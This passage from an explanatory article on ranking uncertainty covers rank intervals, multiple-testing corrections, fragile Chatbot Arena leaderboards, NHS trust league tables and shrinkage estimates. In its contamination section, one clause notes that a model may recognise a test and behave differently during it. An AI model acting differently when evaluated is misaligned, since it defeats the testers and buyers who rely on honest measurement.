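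Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Each zone is scored on upward mobility, or how far children climb the income ladder. Trenton is third with 0.433. Linton, at 0.608, is significantly higher, and Albany, at 0.331, is significantly lower. Gordon's score of 0.443 is too close to Trenton's to distinguish them, and Jordan's 0.413 has too large a standard error. Trenton's interval is therefore 2 to 4, because only one zone is clearly better and only one is clearly worse.

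Each test carries a risk of error, and the risks add up. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on units that are all equal has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, so each test has to be stricter than usual.

Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's 1979 correction. For each model, they run one set of tests for rivals that are better and another for rivals that are worse, and limit the chance of any false result in each set to 2.5%. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four rivals, the smallest must be at most 2.5% / 4, or 0.63%, the next at most 2.5% / 3, or 0.83%, and so on up to 2.5% for the last. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit.

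Suppose the model in third place out of five has p-values of 0.1% and 0.8% against the two models below it, and 0.4% and 15% against the two above. All but the 15% pass, so two models are clearly worse and one is clearly better, which gives an interval of 2 to 3. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.63% for every test, so the 0.8% would fail and the interval would widen to 2 to 4.

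Simultaneous coverage requires stricter tests than marginal coverage. With marginal coverage, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one particular unit. With simultaneous coverage, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the table contains its unit's true rank. In a table of 37 units, the tests have to allow for 36 comparisons to give one unit marginal coverage, and for all 666 pairs to give simultaneous coverage.

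*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a guide to a free software package for these calculations, applies both marginal and simultaneous intervals to the maths scores of 37 countries in PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a marginal interval of 7 to 23. Germany's simultaneous interval was 7 to 24. Ranks at the bottom of the table were much more certain. Colombia's simultaneous interval contained only last place, 37th, and Mexico's and Chile's contained two places each.

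The package sets the threshold by simulation. It repeatedly generates chance errors for all the units, divides each pair's gap by its standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maximums replaces the usual 1.96. For 37 units measured equally well, it is about 3.1 for one unit's rank and nearly 3.9 for the whole table. On the 500-task benchmark from the earlier example, the gap needed to separate two models is about 3 points if only those two are compared, about 5 if one model is compared with 36 rivals, and about 6 if all 37 are compared with each other.

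A marginal interval is valid only for a unit that the reader chose before seeing the results. A British official can use one for the United Kingdom, but a reader who looks up whichever country came first cannot, because coming first is partly luck. Neuhof and Benjamini give the same warning about their own intervals, which have only marginal coverage. A newspaper that prints an interval for every unit should use intervals with simultaneous coverage, since its readers will look at the most striking ones.

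The OECD, which runs PISA, publishes a "range of ranks" for each country, which it calculates with a bootstrap, according to Mogstad and colleagues. They show that such ranges can fall short of their stated coverage when a table has more than two units, while intervals from corrected pairwise tests maintain that coverage even when units are tied. Widening the score intervals until they all contain the true scores at once with the stated probability, then counting overlaps, is also valid, but in Mogstad and colleagues' simulations it generally gave much wider rank intervals than pairwise tests.

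Pairwise tests can also show that the data support very little of a ranking. A housing programme in Seattle and the surrounding county helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods that ranked in the county's top third for upward mobility. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, reports that all but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could have been in the top third. The summary adds that policies of this kind often move people around "to little or no effect." That doesn't follow from the intervals, because neighbourhoods may differ even when the data can't establish which are better. A family with nothing else to go on should still prefer the higher estimate.

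### Correcting for AI judges

Because human votes are expensive, many leaderboards let AI models judge the answers instead, as Artificial Analysis does for part of its Intelligence Index. An AI judge can vote millions of times, which makes the chance error tiny. But its preferences may differ from people's, and a rank interval that ignores this difference can be narrow and still wrong.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines many AI votes with a few human ones. Suppose an AI judge gives a model a 62% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons, judged by both the AI and people, the AI gives the model a 60% win rate and people give it 55%. The AI's figure is 5 points too high on those 500, so the corrected win rate is 57%. The full method can also give the AI votes less weight if they predict the human votes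 poorly.

Chatzi and colleagues then work out which combinations of win rates, for all the models together, are plausible given both kinds of vote. One model ranks above another only if it has the higher win rate in every plausible combination. Counting how many models rank above and below each model gives its rank interval. The intervals are designed to contain every model's true rank at once, with a chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the AI judge agrees with people, but it is approximate and needs a reasonable number of human votes. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 as judges, intervals based on AI votes alone were often inconsistent with people's preferences.

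### Checking a table while results arrive

The methods so far assume that someone calculates the intervals once, after a preset number of tasks. But people look at leaderboards all the time, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference between models. Developers may also stop an expensive test as soon as the order looks clear.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models attempting 2,000 tasks. When they calculated rank intervals once at the end, using Holm's correction at the 5% level, the intervals contained a false statement in fewer than 4% of runs. When they recalculated the intervals 200 times during the run, at least one was wrong in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. With real results from close rivals, the same intervals were wrong at some point in up to 4% of runs.

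Their remedy treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction, λ, on A for every task:

new money = old money × (1 + λ × (A's score − B's score))

The gambler wins the stake if only A passes the task, loses it if only B passes, and neither wins nor loses if both pass or both fail. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. That limit holds no matter how often anyone checks, so reaching 20 units is strong evidence that A is better.

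Nobody knows in advance which fraction is best to bet, so Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with fractions from 0.03 to 0.5. In the earlier 500-task example, A alone passed 33 tasks and B alone passed 28. The five gamblers would have turned 5 units into about 4, so there is no sign that A is better. A table with many models needs a higher threshold, which for 20 models can be as high as 7,600 units for each pair, although the most exact version of the method needs less.

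With this method, the simulation of six equal models produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models from an older public leaderboard to see how early the order on each full benchmark became clear. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, half the tasks settled 50% of the pairs among the top 20 models. On two benchmarks with about 1,200 tasks each, half the tasks settled 2% of the pairs or fewer. Models further apart were easier to separate, and half of MMLU settled 86% of the pairs among all 395 models.

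Narrower questions needed far less testing. Finding the top three of the 395 models took only 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, because the method could drop most models early.

Because the method allows checking at any time, it has less power at the start, when ordinary tests settle more pairs. It also needs a fixed list of models, while real leaderboards keep adding new ones. It works only when all the models attempt the same tasks, so it doesn't apply to votes between pairs. Khosravi and Huo point to a separate method for those.

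### Which models could be the best

A buyer who wants the best model doesn't need the full ranking. A statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best produces a list of plausible winners. In outline, it compares each model with its strongest rival and removes the model only if it is clearly worse. The list has a 95% chance of including the true best.

Suppose ten models attempt the same 500 tasks, the top score is 79%, and every gap has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example. The method has to allow for nine rivals, so it removes a model only if that model trails by at least about 2.4 standard errors. Every model that scores above roughly 75% therefore stays on the list.

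*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied the method to simulated data matched to six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model with the top score was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The lists of plausible winners held 8 to 35 models and included the true best at least 95% of the time. The top rank was similarly unstable in a simulation of Chatbot Arena.

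When dozens of models are almost equally good, the best one will rarely come first, so the figure can be near 0% even though the winner is probably nearly as good. In Smith and Winkler's example, with three alternatives one standard error apart, the best came first 73% of the time. A figure of 58% or less suggests that the top models are closer together than that, or that there are many more of them. A developer that advertises first place on such a benchmark has little evidence that its model is the best.

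The list can cover more than first place. In the PISA data, 12 countries could have been in the top five for maths. A unit can also stay on a list because its score is imprecise rather than because it did well. Jordan came fourth among the five commuting zones, but its standard error was five times Trenton's, so the data could not rule Jordan out of the top two.

### Matching the method to the question

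| A reader's question | Suitable method | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often would each unit come first? | Simulation | Nothing reliable when units are nearly tied | Treats observed gaps as real |
| Do these two units differ? | A test of the gap, or Goldstein and Healy's bars on a chart | A 5% error rate for one pair (an average across pairs for the bars) | No allowance for many comparisons |
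| Where does this unit rank? | Pairwise tests, marginal coverage | 95% for a unit chosen in advance | Fails for a unit chosen because of its rank |
| How much of the whole order is clear? | Pairwise tests, simultaneous coverage | 95% for all ranks at once | Wide intervals in a crowded table |
| Which units could be the best? | Multiple comparisons with the best | 95% that the list includes the best | Long lists, with no order inside them |
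| Is the order clear yet? | Khosravi and Huo's betting method | 95% across all looks | Slower at the start, and needs a fixed list of models |

Arena's rank spread doesn't fit neatly into any row because it covers the whole leaderboard, as simultaneous intervals do, but has no known confidence level. If Arena's score intervals are ordinary 95% intervals, about 21 of the 427 in its November leaderboard would miss the true score, and each miss can distort the spreads of other models. But for any single pair, the overlap rule is stricter than necessary. Arena could avoid both problems by using its existing votes to test the gaps between models directly, with a correction for the number of pairs.

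## What an interval covers, and whether the comparison is like for like

Anyone who puts an interval around a rank has to decide what the data are a sample of. The 500-task example treated the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. But a test also samples subjects, wordings of the question and runs of the model. The same scores give different intervals depending on which of these is treated as the sample.

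### Three sets of intervals from one table

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, tried three choices on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their data covered 15 models and 57 subjects, and they drew 100 questions from each subject. Each model had answered every question under 100 different wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

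This choice does not affect the average gap between two models. It changes only the standard error of that gap, because σ and n in the formula σ / √n now refer to the gaps between the two models across whatever counts as a unit.

When Neuhof and Benjamini counted every answer as a unit, the intervals clearly separated the models. When they counted subjects instead, so that each subject contributed one number per model, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Counting prompt wordings separated the models almost as clearly as counting answers, even after they cut the wordings to a random 57 to match the number of subjects. The overlap therefore doesn't come from having fewer units. It occurs because the models' relative strength varies more between subjects than between wordings.

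An invented example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Model A leads model B by 2 points, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of the answers. With answers as units, the standard error of the gap is 0.07 points, and the lead is more than 27 times as large. With subjects as units, if the lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10 / √57, or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +4.6 points.

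Counting each answer separately exaggerates the evidence when 100 of the answers are to different wordings of one question, because a model that doesn't know the fact will get most of the wordings wrong. The narrow intervals are valid only for this exact set of questions and prompts, and most buyers will use a model on something else. The subject-level intervals are a better guide for them, although MMLU's 57 subjects are not a random sample of all subjects.

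A buyer interested in one subject needs a third kind of interval, with the questions in that subject as units. The models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were tied in virology. On 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest leaving such subjects out of the overall ranking and using a stricter error limit to allow for the selection. The ranking then focuses on subjects where models differ, which changes what it measures and still gives someone whose work resembles virology no reason to prefer the winner.

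With 570,000 answers, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also tested whether each gap was larger than a margin, which they set at 2 points:

count A as better than B only if the data show that (A's true score − B's true score) > 2 points

In the invented example, the 2-point lead fails this test even with answers as units, while a 2.5-point lead would pass easily. With the margin applied, the real models' rank intervals overlapped under all three choices of unit. The margin should be based on what matters in use. If an analyst picks it after looking at the scores, Neuhof and Benjamini advise setting aside part of the data for choosing it.

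### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two of these choices. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

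Suppose two models both score 80% on 200 questions. The steady model always passes the same 160 questions and always fails the other 40. The erratic model has an 80% chance of passing each question. After a single run, the usual formula gives both scores a standard error of 2.8 points. That is right for the steady model's generalized accuracy, but its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no chance error, and running the test ten times would add no information. For the erratic model, ten runs would cut the standard error to 0.9 points on either measure.

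Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. There can therefore be good evidence that one model beat another on a benchmark's questions without good evidence that it is better at such questions in general. The usual formula, which most leaderboards would use, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

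Real tasks fall between the steady and the erratic case. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables of penguins and a set of logical fallacies. On the penguin problems, their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run, but their results varied more between questions. So more runs would help more with the fallacies, while new questions would help more with the penguin problems.

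Keller and colleagues recommend separating these sources of error with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions about the data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a related tool called HiBayES for results nested in layers, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects.

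### Rankings that change with the prompt

A single overall rank can also hide a reversal. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the Bradley-Terry formula so that a model's rating depends on features of the prompt. With length as the only feature,

rating of model i = aᵢ + bᵢ × length of the prompt

Each model's score follows its own straight line as prompts get longer, and two models swap ranks where their lines cross. If A's score starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 for every 100 words while B's stays at 0.2, A is better for prompts under 300 words and B for longer ones.

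Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted the formula to about 55,000 Arena votes and looked at five older models, including two versions of GPT-4. The models' order changed as prompts grew longer. The simultaneous rank intervals were narrow for short prompts and widened with length, until the order of several models could not be determined from the data. The straight lines contribute to the widening, because a small error in a slope becomes a large error far from the typical prompt length.

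An overall Arena rank averages over whatever prompts visitors type. A law firm whose staff paste in long contracts would be relying on a ranking from a different mix of prompts, and collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't correct that mismatch.

### When a few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, that number was two. GPT-4-1106-preview was second, behind GPT-4-0125-preview, and moved into first when they removed its losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

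Nobody could try every combination of votes, so Huang and colleagues estimate how far each vote moves the gap between two models, remove the most influential ones and recalculate the ratings exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, though the method can miss others. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a vote affects a rating more when the result is more surprising. A defeat in an even contest has a weight of 0.5, and a defeat for a model with a 95% chance of winning has a weight of 0.95. Losses to very weak opponents therefore have the most influence, and they may also be the most likely to be mistakes. An AI judge rated both decisive votes as atypical. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

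Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with rankings based on confidence intervals, in which all models that no rival clearly beats share first place.

| Source of votes | Votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
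| Webdev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, an ordinary interval would have shown that the order of the top two models was uncertain. A gap that two votes can close is far inside the margin of error, and when Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. On Webdev Arena, by contrast, the intervals showed a single clear leader, and removing a random 1% of the votes never displaced it in 100 trials. Yet after 160 chosen votes, or 1.5%, were removed, it no longer held first place alone.

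A confidence interval doesn't show whether removing a small share of the votes would change the ranking. It describes how the result would vary between random samples, and a random sample will almost never lack exactly the votes that matter. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. If A wins 50.5% of its votes against B, removing 1% of the votes, all of them wins for A, produces a tie. This is true with 10,000 votes, when A's lead is only one standard error, and with 10 million, when the lead is more than 30 standard errors and the statistical evidence is overwhelming.

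In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) made the general argument and found the same fragility in economics. For example, removing less than 1% of the data from a large trial of public health insurance in Oregon could reverse some of the estimated effects.

How much a small lead matters depends on how far one trusts the votes. If 10 million honest and independent voters prefer A to B by 50.5% to 49.5%, the preference is real but small. But the same people may vote many times, and some may click carelessly or try to manipulate the result. An ordinary interval doesn't account for any of this. At the top of Arena's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon had a 51% chance of beating Gemini 4 Argon. In a direct contest between them, removing 2% of the votes, all of them for Carbon, would erase that lead.

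The MT-bench ranking was the hardest to overturn, and Huang and colleagues think this may be because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-bench also covers only six models, with GPT-4 well ahead of Claude-v1, and a wide gap takes more votes to close regardless of who casts them.

### England's hospital tables of 2025–26

England's National Health Service (NHS) also publishes rank intervals, but they measure something other than chance. Since September 2025 it has ranked its trusts, which run hospitals and other services, every three months. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 on each of a set of metrics, including waiting times and finances. Officials average these scores and use the averages to divide the trusts into four segments, but a trust in financial deficit can't be placed in a segment better than 3. The table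 ranks trusts by segment, then by average score within each segment.

The deficit rule moves some trusts a long way down the table. In NHS England's March 2026 table, Royal Berkshire had the sixth-best average of 134 acute hospital trusts. It ranked 28th because it was in segment 3, and every trust in segments 1 and 2 ranked above it.

NHS England illustrates its intervals with an unnamed "Trust 25" in the top segment. The trust's average score could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6, and its rank from 3rd to 90th. NHS England says the intervals are wide because the trust scores well on many metrics and poorly on others. The calculation in effect treats the metrics as the sample, as Neuhof and Benjamini treated subjects.

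A trust that scores 1 on five metrics and 3 on another five averages 2, and the usual formula gives an interval from about 1.3 to 2.7. A trust that scores 2 on all ten gets an interval with no width, even if each score comes from a handful of patients. A wide interval is a useful sign that the average hides weak spots, but a narrow one doesn't mean that the trust would get the same score with next quarter's patients. The metrics also aren't a random sample, because officials chose them.

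In the second quarter of 2025–26, 38 trusts changed segment. NHS England traced six of the moves to the deficit rule and eight to significant changes in score, and found the other 24 were not significant. It advised strongly against judging performance by segment changes alone, because a trust near a boundary can cross it after a tiny change in score. NHS England reported that 42 trusts changed segment in the third quarter and 15 had significant changes in score.

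The average for Oxleas, a trust in south-east London, worsened by 0.54 points in the second quarter, one of the largest falls in the country. This was mostly because the trust had changed how it reported some waiting times. Its segment improved even so, because it was no longer in deficit.

The trust in first place has also changed. Moorfields Eye Hospital led the first table, as the BBC's *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named* reported. The Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital, led in March 2026 after gaining 0.32 points, which NHS England attributed to a single metric, "implied productivity". By September, Liverpool Heart and Chest led NHS England's *acute trust league table*.

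| Trust | Score, March 2026 | Rank | Score, September 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Marsden | 1.29 | 1 | 1.74 | 6 |
| Liverpool Heart and Chest | 1.48 | 5 | 1.53 | 1 |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | 1.58 | 6 | 1.70 | 4 |
| London North West | 1.85 | 16 | 2.43 | 71 |
| Queen Victoria | 1.69 | 29 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Frimley Health | 2.20 | 45 | 1.81 | 9 |

Liverpool Heart and Chest rose to first place although its score got slightly worse. Queen Victoria's score improved by 0.11 points, but it rose 27 places because it moved from segment 3 to segment 1. New rules may explain some of the movement, since NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* updated the system between the two tables. But large moves also occurred under the old rules. HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table* counted six acute trusts that rose or fell by 30 places or more in the last quarter of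 2025–26.

Wes Streeting, the health secretary who introduced the tables, defended them as a way to inform the public and let patients choose. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, replied in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the rankings left out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival, and were particularly influenced by finances. It also warned that small or remote trusts could rank low because of old buildings or staff shortages. In 2026 the think tank called for the government to scrap the tables, which it said were "actively obscuring" how local services perform, according to HSJ's *League tables ‘obscuring’ trust performance*.

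NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, objected that one table was trying to serve both regulators and patients. A deficit matters much more to a regulator than to a patient who needs a hip operation, who can learn more from the separate tables that NHS England publishes for single metrics such as waiting times. Officials can already use the segments and the scores to decide which trusts need support, so they have little need of the overall table even for that purpose, which is the stronger argument for it.

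### Adjusting for intake

The seven highest-ranked acute trusts in March 2026 were all specialist hospitals. Most don't run a general emergency department, so some of the hardest targets don't apply to them. NHS England warns against comparing a small rural trust with a large teaching hospital. *Explorer for NHS league tables*, a tool from the economics consultancy CEPA, lets readers re-rank the trusts after adjusting for such structural differences, or on a common set of 17 metrics that CEPA calls the "same exam".

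Intervals don't deal with this problem. If a hospital ranks low because its patients are sicker, treating more of them will only make the unfair result more precise. Adjustment means estimating what score a unit would be expected to get given what it had to work with, and judging it by the difference. For schools, the basic formula is

pupil's result = a + b × pupil's earlier result + school's contribution + everything else about the pupil

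Suppose a school's pupils average 20 points in their final exams, but pupils with the same earlier results average 22 nationally. The school's adjusted score is −2. A second school averages 16 points, but similar pupils average 13 nationally, so its adjusted score is +3. The second school ranks below the first on raw scores but above it on adjusted scores.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996) applied this approach to A-levels, the exams that English students take at about 18, using results for 21,654 students at 325 institutions. The raw and adjusted results had a correlation of 0.59, so each accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the other. A school's place in the raw table was therefore a poor guide to how much it had helped its students.

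Adjustment made the comparison fairer but did not remove the chance error. With about 67 students per institution, the data could show which institution was better in only about 17,500 of the 52,650 pairs, or roughly a third. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that even adjusted tables were better suited to finding institutions that deserved a closer look than to passing final judgement on them. Adjustment can also correct only for what someone has measured. If nobody recorded private tutoring, for example, the improvement it made to exam results would be credited to the school.

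Parents choosing a secondary school have to look further ahead, because a child who starts at 11 takes the main exams at 16, and the latest results available when the parents choose are already a year old. When George Leckie and Goldstein included the uncertainty of predicting that far ahead, in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice* (2009), they could separate only a handful of schools from the average and from one another.

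A simple formula shows why larger year groups wouldn't solve this. If schools' true contributions several years apart have a correlation of r, then even someone who knew today's contributions perfectly would face

remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × original spread

With an r of 0.6, an invented but moderate figure, 80% of the original spread remains. A buyer of an AI model is better off in this respect, because the buyer can start using a released model at once and it mostly stays the same, although the work the buyer gives it changes.

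### The AI counterpart of intake

An AI model's score depends partly on what testers and developers give the model, much as a school's results depend partly on its pupils and a hospital's on its patients. Testing practice varies a good deal. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent methods for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

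One such condition is the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, read files and try again after an error. Every entry on SWE-bench Verified pairs a model with a scaffold, so a high rank may be due to either. AI testers can run every model in the same scaffold, an advantage over school inspectors, who can't send the same pupils to every school.

Even so, a common scaffold can favour one model over another. Suppose model A scores 70% in one scaffold and 76% in another, while model B scores 72% and 73%. B wins in the first and A in the second, and no correction produces a single true order. If each company tests its model only in its own scaffold, statisticians can't separate the model's contribution to the score from the scaffold's. Testers can either hold conditions equal or look for the set-up in which each model does best, which they call elicitation. The International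 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated tests, covers elicitation experiments as part of designing an evaluation. Equal conditions suit a buyer who already has a scaffold, while elicitation suits a regulator who wants to know what a model is capable of.

The reasoning budget, or how much computing a model may use on an answer, can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings differ by 23 points. But the user chooses and pays for the budget, unlike a hospital's intake, so adjusting scores to remove its effect would hide something the buyer wants to know. Comparing models at equal cost, or plotting score against cost, keeps that information.

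Prompt wording mattered little in the MMLU data, but only because each model's score was averaged over 100 wordings. If a leaderboard uses a single wording, the part of the standard error that comes from wording is ten times as large. Testers can reduce this error by using several wordings, but this requires more runs.

Contamination is the hardest of these conditions to correct. It occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark has leaked, and a model passes 95% of the leaked questions but 70% of the rest. It scores 72.5% and ranks above an uncontaminated model that passes 72% of both groups. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval around 72.5% without moving it closer to 70%.

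School statisticians can adjust for earlier exam results because someone recorded them, but outsiders seldom know which test questions were in an AI model's training data, or whether the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. The most direct check on contamination is to write new questions after a model's training has ended, match them to the old ones in difficulty, and see whether the model keeps its lead over others.

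## Shrinkage: pulling extreme scores toward the average

Even if testers treat every model alike, a model with an extreme score on a small test is usually closer to average than its score suggests. Shrinkage adjusts for this by moving each score toward the group average, and it moves scores based on less data further.

Suppose that AI models fail 10% of the prompts in a safety test on average, and that their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Model A fails 10 of 50 prompts, or 20%. Model B takes a longer version of the test and fails 320 of 2,000 prompts, or 16%. B is probably less safe than A, even though A's observed failure rate is higher. A's standard error is 5.7 points, and a true rate of 20% would be very rare, because it is more than three standard deviations above the average. A is more likely to be slightly worse than average and to have had bad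 luck. B's standard error is only 0.8 points, so luck explains little of its result.

The formula is

shrunken score = group mean + w × (score − group mean)

w = between-unit variance / (between-unit variance + standard error²)

The between-unit variance is the square of the standard deviation of the true rates, here 3² = 9. A's weight, w, is 9 / (9 + 32) = 0.22, so A keeps about a fifth of its 10-point distance from the mean and moves to 12.2%. B's weight is 9 / (9 + 0.67) = 0.93, so B moves only to 15.6% and now has a higher estimated failure rate than A. If the true rates follow a bell curve, there is about an 89% chance that B's true failure rate is higher than A's.

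A's standard error is uncertain because its formula uses A's own failure rate. Using the group's 10% instead moves A's estimate to 13.3%, still below B's.

### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

A shrunken score keeps part of the chance error and loses part of the unit's real difference from the average. Over many units,

average squared error = w² × standard error² + (1 − w)² × between-unit variance

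Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when w × standard error² equals (1 − w) × between-unit variance, and solving for w gives the formula above. On a test this short, with a standard error of 5.7 points, raw scores (w = 1) have an average squared error of 32. Giving every model the group mean (w = 0) ignores the test results but still reduces the error to 9, and shrunken scores reduce it to 7.

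Statisticians don't know the group mean or the between-unit variance in practice, so they estimate both from the scores. The observed variance is roughly the between-unit variance plus the chance variance. If the scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 4, the between-unit variance is about 25 − 16 = 9, and w is 9/25, or 0.36.

Other models' results can improve the estimate for a given model, odd as that may seem. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) explains why with a puzzle that the statistician Herbert Robbins posed in 1951. Many hidden numbers are each either +1 or −1, and an observer sees each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If there were only one number, the natural guess would be the sign of the observation. But if a large set of observations averages 0.8, about 90% of the hidden numbers must be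 +1. An observation of −0.5 then has a 77% chance of coming from a +1.

Willard James and Charles Stein proved a stronger result in 1961. With four or more units and bell-curve errors of equal, known size, a version of shrinkage toward the observed average has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. This holds even if the units don't resemble each other, although the gain is then small.

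The proof covers the total error across units, not the error for each one. If A's true failure rate is 20%, a shrunken score of 12.2% is almost 8 points too low. Shrinkage makes its largest errors on units that really are exceptional, and those may be the ones that matter most in a safety test.

For schools and hospitals, statisticians usually do all this in one step with a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between institutions and the variation among the people inside them together. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, in *League tables and their limitations*, fitted one to the A-level results of a single English local authority. They estimated a variance of 4.06 between schools and 95.2 between pupils at the same school. The weight for a school with n pupils is therefore

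w = 4.06 / (4.06 + 95.2 / n)

The smallest school entered 8 pupils in a year and the largest 81, so the weights run from 0.25 to 0.78. These weights are rough because, with so few schools, the figure of 4.06 had a standard error of 3.2.

### More accurate scores, less certain ranks

Shrinkage can make ranks less certain even as it makes score estimates more precise. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found this when they compared conception rates among girls aged 13 to 15 across Scotland's health board areas from 1990 to 1992. A multilevel model moved the estimated rates toward the overall average and narrowed their intervals, but it widened the intervals around the ranks, especially for the Western Isles, a thinly populated chain of islands. The firmest conclusions available were that the Western Isles ranked in the lower quarter, Highland and Lanark in the lower half, and four other boards in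 the top half.

Shrinkage can make two models harder to tell apart because it reduces the gap between their scores more than it reduces the uncertainty in that gap. If all models have the same standard error, and w is the weight given to each model's own score, shrinkage multiplies the gap by w but multiplies its standard error by √w, which is larger. Take two models that fail 20% and 10% of prompts, each with a standard error of 4 points and a weight of 0.36. The gap falls from 10 points to 3.6, while its standard error falls from 5.7 to 3.4. The estimated probability that the first model is really worse drops from 96% to 86%.

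The wider rank intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation of fertility clinics treated the gaps between raw scores as the true gaps. Starting from shrunken scores largely removes that weakness, as long as the units form one group.

The same effect appeared among New York heart surgeons. The state published their death rates by name, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analysed the first 17 of the 87 surgeons listed. Before shrinkage, three of the 17 had rates significantly different from the state average of 2.99%, and they could confidently place five in one half of the ranking. After shrinkage, these numbers fell to one and two. The highest death rate, 5.45%, came from 222 operations, and the next highest, 5.14%, came from 636. A rough calculation from the published figures shrinks these rates to about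 4.1% and 4.4%, which reverses their order.

### Why sorted shrunken scores are not the best ranks

An obvious next step is to sort the shrunken scores and publish the result. But a rank counts how many rivals are ahead, regardless of how far ahead they are, so the best estimate of a score doesn't automatically give the best estimate of a rank. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, recommend estimating the rank directly:

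expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other unit is ahead

Sorting models by shrunken rate can give a different order from sorting them by expected rank. Suppose five models have shrunken failure rates of 12% for model Y, 11.5% for model X and 10.5% for each of the other three, and rank 1 goes to the highest failure rate. Y's rate is uncertain by 2.5 points because Y took a short test, and the other rates are uncertain by 0.3 points. Sorting by shrunken rate puts Y first. But there is a 42% chance that X's true rate is higher than Y's, and a 28% chance for each of the other three, so Y's expected rank is 1 + 0.42 + 3 × 0.28, or about 2.2. X's expected rank is 1.6, because X has a 58% chance of being below Y and is almost certainly above the other three. Sorting by expected rank therefore puts X first.

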